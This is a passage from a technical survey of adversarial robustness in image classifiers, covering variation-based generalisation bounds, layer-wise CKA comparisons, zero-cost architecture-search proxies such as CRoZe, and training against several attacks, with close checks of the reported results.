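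No such proof exists for nonlinear networks, so the evidence comes from measurements. The experiments used 15 trained ResNet-18 networks per source and computed variation at 315 saved checkpoints. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sources and targets, all the points lay under a line with a fairly small slope. When the source was StAdv, the pixel-displacement attack, a straight line fitted badly because target variation rose more steeply when source variation was close to zero. Reducing a small source variation further might then lower target variation considerably, but a small source variation would also give less assurance of low target variation than the line suggests. Randomly initialised networks had different slopes, so a slope measured on one kind of network may not hold for another.

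They then used the fitted slopes to predict the loss under unseen attacks. The networks marked "penalty" had a training penalty on variation:

| Training | Test | Source variation | Predicted limit on loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 4.90 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 4.90 | 9.87 | 5.13 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, penalty | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 0.98 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, penalty | StAdv | 0.98 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
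| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.78 | 18.52 | 2.65 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 0.78 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| ℓ2, 0.5, penalty | ℓ2, 1 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

A ten-class network that gives every label equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so a limit of 12.85 or 18.52 rules out almost nothing. For the networks with a penalty, the limits are much closer to the measured losses.

In the last two rows, the measured loss is above the predicted limit, which is impossible for a valid bound. Some input to the calculation must have been too small, perhaps the fitted slope, the Lipschitz constant or the measured variation. PGD searches for the two versions with the most distant features but can miss them, which makes measured variation too low, just as missing adversarial examples makes measured robust accuracy too high.

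### A spread over a list and a worst case over a set

Ha and colleagues computed the standard deviation of a feature across conditions, but the theorem uses the largest distance between any two of the feature's values. Only the largest distance matters to an attacker who can choose the condition. Suppose a feature has the value 1 under 17 conditions and 0 under the 18th. Its standard deviation is 0.23, and the largest distance is 1. Adding 82 conditions that leave the feature at 1 lowers the standard deviation to 0.10, but the largest distance is still 1.

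The standard deviation of a single feature can't exceed half the largest distance between its readings, and that distance can't exceed the true maximum over any perturbation set that contains the listed images. A large standard deviation therefore proves that the variation is large, but a small one doesn't rule out large variation, because the list may omit the harmful change or contain too few examples of it to raise the standard deviation much.

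A designer could apply the theorem to the 18 listed versions of each image by treating them as the whole perturbation set and using the largest distance instead of the standard deviation. But the bound would cover only the loss on those 18 versions, which anyone with labels can measure directly. The theorem helps with unseen perturbations only through an expansion function, and nobody has shown that one exists between a list of corruptions and all other possible changes to an image.

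### Training with a penalty on variation

Even a loose bound can suggest a training method. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal add the source variation to the usual adversarial training loss:

minimise the average over images of [ max over x′ in S of the loss at x′ + λ · max over x′, x″ in S of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search for the second maximum starts from two random points near the image and uses PGD to move their features apart, projecting both points back into S after each step. In the main experiments, h is the entire network, so the features are the output scores and σ is 1.

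They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty, using λ = 1 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ∞:

| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ2 with penalty | ℓ∞ training | ℓ∞ with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.49% | 85.21% | 82.83% | 72.91% |
| Training attack | 66.65% | 67.38% | 47.47% | 48.84% |
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 6.44% | 13.43% | 28.09% | 33.69% |
| ℓ2, 1 | 34.72% | 40.74% | 24.94% | 24.38% |
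| StAdv | 0.76% | 34.40% | 4.38% | 18.62% |
| All attacks, including recolouring | 0.33% | 11.77% | 2.48% | 12.59% |

In the rows for unseen attacks, an image counts as correct only if the network also withstands the training attack. Accuracy under the training attack hardly changed, so that score alone would not have shown the improvement. Over three runs with ℓ2 training, mean accuracy under StAdv rose from 1.21% to 33.70%, a gain much larger than the standard deviation of about five points across runs for the networks with a penalty. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because Square Attack found no errors that the gradient attacks had missed.

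The penalty lowers clean accuracy by ten points with ℓ∞ training, and it can triple the compute needed for adversarial training. Using one PGD step for both the attack and the penalty kept most of the benefit under ℓ2 but didn't work well under ℓ∞, where one-step training is FGSM training. The gains also varied across datasets. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ training, accuracy under all the attacks together rose only from 2.42% to 3.48%.

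Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal also combined the penalty with perceptual adversarial training, which limits perturbations by a measure closer to human judgements of similarity. With the smaller of two training budgets, accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and recolouring together rose from 2.1% to 24.9%. Accuracy under ℓ∞ alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%, so the improvement came from balancing accuracy across the attacks.

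One test shows overfitting to the search procedure. A ResNet-18 trained on a recolouring attack with 10 search steps had 86.62% accuracy under that attack, but only 39.11% when the attack took 100 steps within the same colour limits. A network trained with the penalty had 72.92% accuracy under the 100-step attack. The penalty discourages large changes in the output scores anywhere in the set of allowed perturbations, which makes it harder for a network to resist a short search while remaining vulnerable to a longer one.

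### When the attacker changes

Dai and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025, considering a defender who learns about new attacks one at a time and has to update a deployed network quickly. They replaced variation with a simpler penalty, the largest distance between the output scores for the clean image and those for a perturbed version. If this distance is R, the variation lies between R and 2R, because the scores for any two perturbed versions are each within R of the clean image's scores. The search then has to adjust only one perturbed image instead of two.

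They also tried penalties that compare a clean image with a randomly perturbed copy and involve no search at all. The table shows WideResNet-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ at 8/255 and tested under 12 attacks:

| Penalty | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Mean of 12 attacks | All 12 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.53% | 50.98% | 6.34% | 48.66% | 1.31% |
| Variation | 82.58% | 51.53% | 18.98% | 50.50% | 5.08% |
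| Distance from clean | 83.18% | 51.47% | 19.50% | 50.02% | 5.52% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.65% | 46.12% | 34.57% | 52.06% | 6.28% |
| Uniform noise | 78.04% | 40.59% | 42.25% | 51.63% | 8.36% |

The two noise penalties gave the best results on the unseen attacks as a group, although neither involves searching for a worst case. This partly supports average measurements such as the standard deviation, since steadiness under random changes was associated with greater robustness to several of these attacks. But the networks with noise penalties lost 5 and 10 points of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, while the two worst-case penalties preserved it. With any of the penalties, the network still failed on more than 90% of images when an attacker could choose among all 12 attacks.

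Dai and colleagues then introduced ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and recolouring attacks in sequence. Initial training on ℓ2 with a penalty on distance from the clean scores gave 31.27% accuracy under all four attacks together, compared with 1.24% without the penalty. The penalty increased the initial training time from 9 hours to 17.

The penalty also slowed forgetting. Fine-tuning the network on StAdv alone lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 69.84% to 62.22%, less than a third of the drop without the penalty. After further fine-tuning on ℓ∞ alone, StAdv accuracy was 47.33%, more than four times its value without the penalty. Even with the penalty, StAdv accuracy had dropped to 25.77% by the end of the sequence, after fine-tuning on recolouring.

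Fine-tuning on a new attack could make the network less robust overall. After fine-tuning on StAdv, accuracy under all four attacks together fell from 31.27% to 21.14%, because accuracy also fell under the ℓ∞ attack, which the network had not yet trained on. Including earlier attacks in the fine-tuning worked better, with accuracy under all four together ending at 34.92% with the penalty and 29.44% without it. In a separate test on ImageNette, adding a noise penalty during fine-tuning often lowered accuracy under the old and new attacks together, so noise can replace the worst-case penalty only in initial training.

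### How a network can pass the test and still be useless

A network whose features are the same for every image has zero spread and zero variation, but it is useless because it gives every image the same label. The theorem still holds for this network, since its loss is equally bad under S and T and the gap is therefore zero. A bound on the gap has to be read together with the loss on the known attack, and a spread together with clean accuracy.

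Milder versions of the problem occur in practice. Hou and Liu argue that stronger adversarial training makes features more invariant but loses fine distinctions between images. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, a ResNet-18 had 75.42% clean accuracy after standard training and 55.62% after adversarial training at 8/255. A search that only minimised the spread could favour networks that discard details needed for classification.

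A separate difficulty is that these measurements depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the weights of a linear classifier that reads them by ten leaves every prediction the same under every perturbation, but makes the spread and the variation ten times larger. A ratio of 2.48 between two networks could in principle come from a difference in scale alone.

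The full bound doesn't have this defect, because σ shrinks by the same factor that V grows by. In the numerical example, V rises from 0.1 to 1 and σ falls from 2 to 0.2, so the limit is still 0.28. Comparing networks by spread or variation alone leaves out the part of the formula that corrects for scale.

Using the output scores as features, as Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal do, only partly solves the problem. Dividing all of a network's output scores by ten lowers its confidence and its variation without changing any prediction. Similar rescaling may explain part of the drop in variation from 4.90 to 0.98 with ℓ∞ training, because the penalty raised the loss under the training attack from 0.93 to 1.26 while accuracy under that attack stayed about the same. Rescaling can't explain the whole effect, since it wouldn't have improved accuracy under StAdv.

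### Normalising the measurement

The simplest correction divides the spread by the average length of the feature vectors, which cancels any uniform change of scale. It doesn't help if only some features are on a different scale, because a feature that the classifier ignores can have very large values and dominate the result. Dividing each feature by its own standard deviation over clean images fixes that, but it magnifies features that are almost constant and carry little information.

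Comparisons between architectures must also account for the number of features. If one network has four times as many features as another and each feature varies by the same amount, the Euclidean distance between its feature vectors is twice as large. A per-feature average avoids this, but variation as defined in the theorem does not.

A better yardstick is how far the features can move before the label changes. Return to networks A and B, but suppose that photographs of dogs now read −0.4 in A and 0.78 in B, and that each network puts its threshold halfway between clean cats and clean dogs:

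| Network | Clean cat | Clean dog | Threshold | Blurred cat | Spread | Spread ÷ gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

Network A now labels the blurred cat correctly and B doesn't, although A's spread is still seven times as large. Dividing each network's spread by its gap between the classes ranks the two networks correctly.

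With many features and a linear classifier, let m be the lead of the correct label over a rival, and let w be the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. Moving the features by Δh changes the lead by at most ‖w‖ · ‖Δh‖, so the rival can't overtake as long as

‖Δh‖ < m / ‖w‖

Rescaling the features multiplies both sides by the same factor. A network with constant features also fails this test, because it predicts one label for everything and the lead m is negative for every image of another class. However, computing m requires labels, so this test loses one advantage that the plain spread had over measuring accuracy.

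### The choice of layer

An attack doesn't disturb all layers equally. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared clean and attacked features layer by layer, using a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the clean features in a matrix X with one row per image and the attacked features in a matrix Y, and subtract the mean from each column. Then

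CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the images have the same geometric arrangement in both matrices, and near 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. Rotating the features or multiplying them all by ten has no effect, and the two matrices may have different numbers of columns, so CKA can compare different layers and different networks.

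In a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, clean and attacked features were very similar in the early layers, but the similarity fell to nearly zero by the last layer. On two subsets of ImageNet, up to a third of the layers were hardly affected. The CIFAR-10 network had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, yet measuring only its early layers would have made it look robust. Averaging over all layers would have partly hidden the drop in similarity.

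In the adversarially trained network, a WideResNet-28-10, the features stayed similar until roughly the last ten layers. Even so, the attack reduced its accuracy from 87.6% on clean images to 44.2%, turning about half of its correct answers into errors.

The late layers also changed most during training. After robust overfitting set in at about epoch 30, their features moved away from their state at that epoch, while the early layers barely changed. The final network had 98.2% accuracy on attacked training images, more than twice its accuracy on attacked test images. A designer should therefore measure features near the output and on images the network hasn't trained on.

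Adversarial training also made distant layers of the same network more alike, especially with larger perturbation budgets. In the conference version of the paper, Cianfarani and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that encouraging low-dimensional features can increase robustness. If many features carry nearly the same information, a per-feature average counts that information many times, and a change in the few remaining features barely affects the average.

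### What similarity measures miss

CKA corrects for scale, but unlike the standard deviation across conditions, it can't detect a shift that is the same for every image. Suppose blur adds the same vector to the features of every image. Subtracting the column means removes that vector, so CKA is exactly 1. But if the vector points towards "dog", the network may label every blurred photograph a dog. Cianfarani and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work in which deleting feature components that matter for accuracy hardly changed CKA, though they argue that this doesn't affect their comparisons.

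They also used CKA to compare networks trained against different attacks. The features of the ℓ2-trained and ℓ∞-trained networks were about as similar as those of two networks trained against the same attack. The ℓ∞-trained network resembled the one trained on JPEG perturbations more than those trained on snow or on Gabor noise, which adds striped textures.

These similarities don't translate directly into accuracy. In Dai and colleagues' 2025 experiments with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture, the ℓ2-trained network was far less accurate under ℓ∞ attack than the ℓ∞-trained one. The ℓ∞-trained network was also more accurate under the Gabor attack (68.94%) than under the JPEG attack (54.02%), although its features should be closer to those of a JPEG-trained network than to those of a Gabor-trained one. The Gabor and JPEG attacks differ in strength, which may explain the second result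 but not the first, since both networks faced the same ℓ∞ attack with the same budget.

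## Searching and training for robustness to several perturbations

If one attack is too narrow, the obvious remedy is to use several. A search can score each candidate on a list of perturbations, and training can draw its examples from a list of attacks. Both require deciding how to combine the results and how to handle the extra computation.

### Combining several attacks into one score

Suppose candidate architecture A keeps 60% accuracy under FGSM, 50% under a colour attack and 10% under an ℓ1 attack, while candidate B keeps 45%, 40% and 30%. A search that ranks candidates by average accuracy would choose A (40% against 38.3%), while one that ranks them by their lowest accuracy would choose B (30% against 10%). Union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under all three attacks, can't exceed the lowest figure, so it is at most 10% for A and 30% for B. Calculating it exactly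 requires results for each image.

WsrNet, a 2023 search, was an early attempt to score candidate architectures over a wide range of attack strengths instead of one. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) reports that WsrNet's search took 4 GPU-days and that the network it found had 43.91% accuracy under AutoAttack after adversarial training. In the same comparison, PDARTS, whose search doesn't consider attacks, took 0.3 GPU-days and found a network with 48.52% accuracy. Scoring candidates over more attack strengths doesn't help much if the rest of the search ranks them badly.

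### How CRoZe scores an untrained network

*Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* avoids training the candidates at all. Its proxy, CRoZe, gives each candidate random weights and one batch of images, then compares the network with a deliberately disturbed copy of itself:

1. For each layer m, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θₘ. Move the weights a distance β‖θₘ‖ in the direction that raises the loss. The result is the copy.
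2. Perturb the images with one FGSM step against the copy.
3. Run the clean images through the original and the perturbed images through the copy. Record each layer's features, zₘ and zʳₘ.
4. Compute the gradient of each network's loss with respect to its own weights, gₘ and gʳₘ, and take one training step in each network. Call the new weights wₘ and wʳₘ.

The score is

sum over layers of (1 + cos(zₘ, zʳₘ)) × (1 + cos(wₘ, wʳₘ)) × |cos(gₘ, gʳₘ)|

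where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A layer with cosines of 0.8, 0.99 and 0.5 adds 1.8 × 1.99 × 0.5, or about 1.79.

Similar features suggest that the perturbation won't change the prediction. Similar weights suggest that one set of weights could handle both clean and perturbed images. Aligned gradients suggest that learning one task won't disrupt the other.

Because the formula takes an absolute value, gradients that point in exactly opposite directions count as perfect agreement, even though a step that helps on clean images would then hurt on perturbed ones. The score also sums over layers instead of averaging, so extra layers can raise it even if the gradients in each layer agree less. This may favour large networks, and CRoZe's CIFAR-10 picks had the most parameters of the seven methods compared, at 5.52 million.

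The weight term probably varies little between architectures. If β is 0.1 and the gradient is at right angles to the weights, the cosine before the training step is 0.995 in every layer of every network, and a small training step won't change it much.

### What the proxy predicts

Ha and colleagues compared the proxy's ranking of NAS-Bench-201 networks with the networks' accuracies after standard training on CIFAR-10. SynFlow is an older proxy computed from the weights alone.

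| Accuracy predicted | CRoZe | SynFlow | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.747 |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.826 | 0.778 | 0.756 |
| Weather corruptions | 0.743 | 0.673 | 0.674 |
| Digital corruptions | 0.565 | 0.554 | 0.489 |
| Blur | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.229 |
| Noise | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

CRoZe leads in every row, but its rank correlations with blur and noise are weak, and two other old proxies did better on noise. In the supplement, CRoZe's correlation with accuracy under PGD at 1/255 is only 0.188.

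These networks rank in nearly the same order on clean and FGSM accuracy, so any good predictor of clean accuracy will also predict FGSM accuracy. This makes CRoZe's high figure for FGSM less impressive. CRoZe predicts clean and FGSM accuracy almost equally well but predicts PGD accuracy badly, as one would expect from a proxy that mainly measures how well a network will learn.

Across 500 adversarially trained networks, CRoZe's scores had a correlation of 0.723 with clean accuracy, 0.501 with PGD accuracy and 0.458 with AutoAttack accuracy. Parameter count alone had correlations of 0.678, 0.429 and 0.375.

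The type of input perturbation hardly matters for CRoZe. When Ha and colleagues replaced the FGSM step with random Gaussian noise, the average correlation for adversarially trained networks stayed at 0.566. CRoZe therefore doesn't seem overfitted to FGSM, although FGSM accuracy is one of the few things it predicts well.

Combining proxies can help more than refining one. SNIP estimates how much the loss depends on each weight, and NASWOT measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. Together they had a correlation of 0.543 with PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding CRoZe raised it to 0.633. On ImageNet16-120, a reduced version of ImageNet, the correlation was 0.707 for CRoZe alone but 0.259 for all three together, so the best combination on one dataset may do poorly on another.

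### Which terms matter

Ha and colleagues also removed terms from the formula. These are the correlations on NAS-Bench-201:

| Terms in the score | FGSM, standard training | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.701 | 0.329 |
| Features and weights | 0.762 | 0.431 |
| Features and gradients | 0.824 | 0.489 |
| Weights and gradients | 0.827 | 0.507 |
| All three | 0.826 | 0.501 |

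The gradient term seems to account for most of the improvement, though the table has no row for gradients alone. Adding the feature term to the other two gives no further improvement.

The case for combining all three terms depends heavily on one FGSM result in the larger DARTS space. The full proxy chose a network with 22.38% accuracy under FGSM, while the reduced versions chose networks with between 15.71% and 16.87%. On corruptions, the full proxy's network scored 74.63%, slightly below the 74.91% of the network chosen by features and gradients. In NAS-Bench-201, every version except features alone chose the same top network. The top three networks chosen by features and gradients averaged 48.20% under FGSM, compared with 43.87% for the full proxy's top three.

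### The networks CRoZe selected

Ha and colleagues searched the DARTS space by sampling 5,000 architectures, concentrating the later samples around the best-scoring ones. They repeated each search three times and gave all the selected networks the same standard training. PC-DARTS and DrNAS search for architectures with high clean accuracy.

| Search | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | Search time (hours) |
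|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-DARTS | 95.14% | 73.57% | 17.74% | 2.3 |
| DrNAS | 94.18% | 71.79% | 15.63% | 13.0 |
| RobNet | 94.94% | 72.49% | 14.69% | 76.1 |
| AdvRush | 93.44% | 71.43% | 14.94% | 69.8 |
| SynFlow | 92.15% | 70.74% | 12.65% | 2.8 |
| CRoZe | 94.34% | 74.11% | 20.51% | 4.7 |

CRoZe beat the two searches designed for robustness, RobNet and AdvRush, in about a fifteenth of the time. Its lead over PC-DARTS is much less certain. PC-DARTS took half as long as CRoZe. It trailed by half a point on corruptions and by 2.8 points under FGSM, where its standard deviation across three searches was 3.4 points. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, PC-DARTS did better than CRoZe on corruptions.

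The comparison of networks with standard training doesn't include PGD, and its FGSM figures depend heavily on the set-up. Mok and colleagues reported 55.91% for their AdvRush network after standard training, nearly four times the figure here. This gap is far larger than any difference between the architectures in the table, and could be due to different training recipes, attack settings or search outcomes.

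### A five-attack average that depends on one attack

After adversarial training, CRoZe's network had the highest average over five attacks. SPSA estimates gradients by trying small random changes, and LGV transfers perturbations computed on other networks. The last two columns are recalculated from the individual results:

| Search | PGD | C&W | SPSA | LGV | AutoAttack | Mean | Mean without C&W |
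|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC-DARTS | 52.16% | 9.85% | 86.00% | 79.32% | 48.82% | 55.23% | 66.58% |
| DrNAS | 54.66% | 6.44% | 85.86% | 79.64% | 52.40% | 55.80% | 68.14% |
| RobNet | 50.62% | 22.91% | 80.85% | 77.79% | 46.34% | 55.70% | 63.90% |
| AdvRush | 53.89% | 6.68% | 84.81% | 79.61% | 51.88% | 55.37% | 67.55% |
| GradNorm | 49.86% | 12.02% | 77.18% | 73.27% | 46.69% | 51.80% | 61.75% |
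| SynFlow | 45.95% | 26.50% | 75.78% | 74.14% | 42.45% | 52.96% | 59.58% |
| CRoZe | 52.17% | 19.13% | 83.43% | 76.85% | 48.14% | 55.94% | 65.15% |

An early version of the paper printed averages of 55.60% for DrNAS and 55.57% for AdvRush, which don't match their columns. The published version corrects both, but still prints 51.61% for GradNorm, although its columns average 51.80%. Correcting DrNAS's average cuts CRoZe's lead to 0.14 points.

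Even that lead comes entirely from C&W, the attack Carlini and Wagner introduced. DrNAS is ahead by two to five points under each of the other four attacks, and CRoZe falls to fourth without C&W.

The C&W results look wrong for a test at the usual budget. If C&W had searched the same perturbation set as AutoAttack, it would have broken the DrNAS network on at least 46% of the test images after all four of AutoAttack's attacks had failed on them, which is hard to believe for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

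A difference in perturbation sets is a more likely explanation. In its original form, C&W searches for a small perturbation that causes an error, without a fixed limit on its size. Ha and colleagues give neither a norm nor a budget for the attack, so their test may have counted errors from perturbations much larger than 8/255. The ranking under C&W is also nearly the reverse of the ranking under AutoAttack, with a correlation of −0.96, so averaging the two partly cancels the information in each.

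SPSA, by contrast, was too weak. It lowered the PC-DARTS network's accuracy by only 0.02 points, and RobNet's accuracy under SPSA was higher than its clean accuracy of 80.53%, which can't happen with a properly working attack. The average therefore includes one attack that is probably too permissive and another that barely works. Under AutoAttack, the most reliable of the five, DrNAS leads by more than four points.

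### Fifteen proxies and a predictor

*An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* measured how much information about robustness untrained networks contain. It fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to 80% of the distinct NAS-Bench-201 networks, using 15 proxies as inputs. The figures below are R² on the remaining 20% for CIFAR-10. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

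| Accuracy predicted | All 15 proxies | Most useful proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| FGSM, 1/255 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| APGD, 1/255 | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Square Attack, 1/255 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

One proxy was nearly enough to predict clean accuracy but useless for predicting PGD and APGD accuracy. This did not hold on ImageNet16-120, where a single proxy predicted PGD and APGD accuracy about as well as clean accuracy. The five most useful proxies also differed from attack to attack.

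Fitting the combined predictor required the measured accuracies of more than 5,000 trained networks, which researchers already had for NAS-Bench-201 but wouldn't have for a new search space.

### A proxy without adversarial examples

Feng and colleagues start from a bound on how fast a network can learn. Under certain assumptions, its loss after training for time t is at most exp(−λt) times its initial loss. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a table comparing how different images would change the weights. The same bound applies to adversarial examples, but generating those takes time, so Feng and colleagues use two substitutes:

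- For the initial adversarial loss, they use the curvature measure from AdvRush.
- For the kernel of the adversarial examples, they use the kernel of the clean images with its sign reversed, because they found that fast learning on clean images went with lower adversarial accuracy.

The score is

R = −exp(K·t) × ‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖ / h

where K is the average entry of the clean kernel, standing in for its smallest eigenvalue, z is the sign of the loss gradient scaled to length 1, and h is the distance from x to the second point, x + hz. The second substitution relies on an observed correlation, so R is no longer a strict bound on the adversarial loss. The correlation may also fail elsewhere. In Wu and colleagues' dataset, the networks with the best clean accuracy after adversarial training were nearly always the most robust.

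Feng and colleagues used the proxy to score 1,000 random DARTS architectures, then adversarially trained the best-scoring one. It reached 52.75% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 49.97% under AutoAttack, the highest in their main comparison. That comparison omits DrNAS and AdvRush, which both exceeded 51% in Ha and colleagues' tests. AdvRush also reached 50.05% in its own paper. These figures are hard to compare exactly because training differed, but they cast doubt on the new network's top ranking.

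The search took 0.017 GPU-days, or about 24 minutes, while CRoZe took 0.2 GPU-days. Most of this twelvefold difference arose because the new search scored only a fifth as many candidates. The new proxy took about 1.5 seconds per candidate and CRoZe about 3.4, though they ran on different graphics cards.

Feng and colleagues also report 69.21% for their network and 52.17% for CRoZe's under 7-step PGD, supposedly with the same settings. Their 17-point lead shrinks to 1.8 points under AutoAttack, so the settings probably differed. The step size they give, 8/2550, also makes the attack weak, because seven steps cover at most 5.6/255, which is short of the 8/255 limit unless the attack starts from a random point.

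When they trained the network they had chosen on CIFAR-10 on Tiny-ImageNet, it showed the very problem that multi-attack searches should avoid:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDARTS | 45.94% | 24.36% | 22.74% |
| Feng and colleagues | 53.92% | 32.81% | 15.72% |

An eight-point lead under FGSM became a seven-point deficit under PGD. On the full ImageNet, after fast adversarial training, their network outperformed CRoZe's under both attacks, scoring 11.96% to CRoZe's 9.67% under PGD.

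For a broader test, they adversarially trained 223 DARTS networks. Their proxy had a Kendall correlation of 0.33 with accuracy under attack, compared with 0.23 for the best older proxy, but they did not include CRoZe in the comparison. The proxy also favours architectures without skip connections, which Feng and colleagues consider a mistake because such networks are hard to train.

### One update under three training methods

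Training on several attacks changes the weights themselves instead of the choice of architecture. The methods differ in how they use the attacks at each update:

- **Average training** perturbs each image with every attack and lowers the mean loss.
- **Worst-case training** also tries every attack, but keeps only the example with the highest loss for each image.
- **Sampled training** draws one attack and ignores the others until the next update.

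Take one image and one weight, with a learning rate of 0.1. An update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weight.

| Attack | Loss | Gradient for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| ℓ1 | 1.5 | −3.0 |
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Average training uses the mean gradient, −0.2, and raises the weight by 0.02. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradients have opposite signs, so they nearly cancel. Worst-case training uses only the ℓ1 gradient and raises the weight by 0.3. Sampled training changes the weight by −0.2, +0.3 or −0.04, depending on which attack is drawn. The average change is also 0.02, but any single update may be far from it.

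If each of these three attacks takes 10 steps, average training needs 33 gradient computations per image, worst-case training needs 31, and sampled training needs 11. With 21 such attacks, average training needs 231 and worst-case training needs 211, while sampled training still needs 11.

Worst-case training matches union accuracy most closely, since an image counts towards union accuracy only if its most damaging attack fails. However, an attack with a very large budget can produce the highest loss on almost every image, so the model rarely trains on the others.

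RAMP (2024) tried to reduce the conflict within a single network. Xie and colleagues describe its two main parts as gradient projection, which accounts for how update directions agree, and logit pairing, which encourages similar output scores under different perturbations. RAMP was designed for several norms, not for colour changes.

### Choosing the next attack

Sampled training takes little compute but can reduce overall robustness. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network already trained on ℓ∞ attacks on one attack after another, for three epochs each. The changes in accuracy over all pairs of attacks added up to a net loss. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most of the other attacks, such as snow and blur, but training on most of those other attacks reduced ℓp robustness. Fine-tuning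 on the Pixel attack lowered accuracy even under Pixel itself.

Their analysis of two attacks gives a limit on how far the weights can safely move. Let d be the length of the move, G the length of the gradient of the average adversarial loss, and ψ the angle between that gradient and the second attack's gradient. If λ is the largest curvature of the average loss, its change is at most about

−G · d · cos ψ + ½ · λ · d²

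which is negative as long as d is below 2G · cos ψ / λ. With G = 1, λ = 10 and cos ψ = 0.5, the limit is 0.1. If the attacks conflict more and cos ψ falls to 0.1, the limit is 0.02.

Their method, CAS, treats the attacks like slot machines with unknown and changing payouts. An attack earns a reward if its own loss has recently fallen, and also if other attacks' losses fell while training was using it. Suppose the loss under blur dropped from 1.2 to 1.0 between two blur updates, and ℓ2 supplied three of the four updates counted in that interval. ℓ2 then gets three-quarters of log(1.2/1.0), or about 0.14. This assigns credit only roughly, because the fourth update may have caused the whole improvement.

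The score for drawing attack v is

exp(α · reward) + √(2 · log N / Nᵥ)

where N is the total number of draws, Nᵥ is the number of draws of v, and α sets the influence of the reward. The second term keeps neglected attacks in play. After 1,000 draws it is 1.18 for an attack used 10 times and 0.37 for one used 100 times. CAS then draws attacks at random in proportion to their scores and any importance weights the user has set.

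Wang and colleagues fine-tuned networks with 21 attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, a perceptual attack and 17 others, including fog, JPEG and elastic distortion. They report that their method, CAS, gave better overall robustness than earlier sampling methods with little computation, while clean accuracy stayed high. CAS generates only one kind of adversarial example per update, so the computation per update doesn't grow with the number of attacks.

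### Separate paths for different attacks

Xie and colleagues argue that some attacks conflict too much for one set of weights to handle. Their method, TaFD, sorts attacks by the frequencies they change, since norm-bounded attacks mostly add fine detail and colour attacks mostly change broad areas.

During training, TaFD computes an average frequency profile for each attack and clusters the profiles into six groups. A small classifier learns to recognise the group from the image. At several points in the main network, TaFD splits the features into frequency bands with learned filters and sends the image through a separate convolution for its group. All groups share the remaining layers.

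The CIFAR-100 results show the trade-off. Union accuracy can't exceed the lower of two accuracies, which gives the last column:

| Method | ℓ∞ attack | Colour attack (ACE) | Highest possible union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 4.7% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 13.6% |

RAMP matched the ℓ∞ accuracy of a network trained only on the ℓ∞ attack. TaFD is far more balanced but loses nearly half of that accuracy. Xie and colleagues mainly measure average accuracy, which can rise even if union accuracy doesn't. They report gains of up to 11.3 points over the strongest rival method, with competitive clean accuracy.

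Training TaFD takes a lot of compute because it generates an example for every attack on every image. With the seven attacks in the main experiment, each update takes about as much compute as average training. An attacker can also target the classifier, since an image sent to the wrong path may be easier to misclassify. The choice of path is discrete and has no useful gradient, so Xie and colleagues let the attacks use a smooth approximation of it. A gradient-free attack such as Square Attack would be a valuable check on that approximation.

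### One network for many budgets

Hou and Liu tackle a narrower problem, in which the attack stays the same and only its budget varies. Their network, TCN, takes the budget ε as a second input. A small added network converts ε into a scale Γ and a shift B for each feature channel:

new features = (1 + Γ(ε)) × features + B(ε)

Training draws budgets from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with extra weight on clean images. The additions increase the number of parameters by 4.6% and the computation for a prediction by less than 0.1%. These are Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD, with the mean over all five budgets in the last column:

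| Network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Mean |
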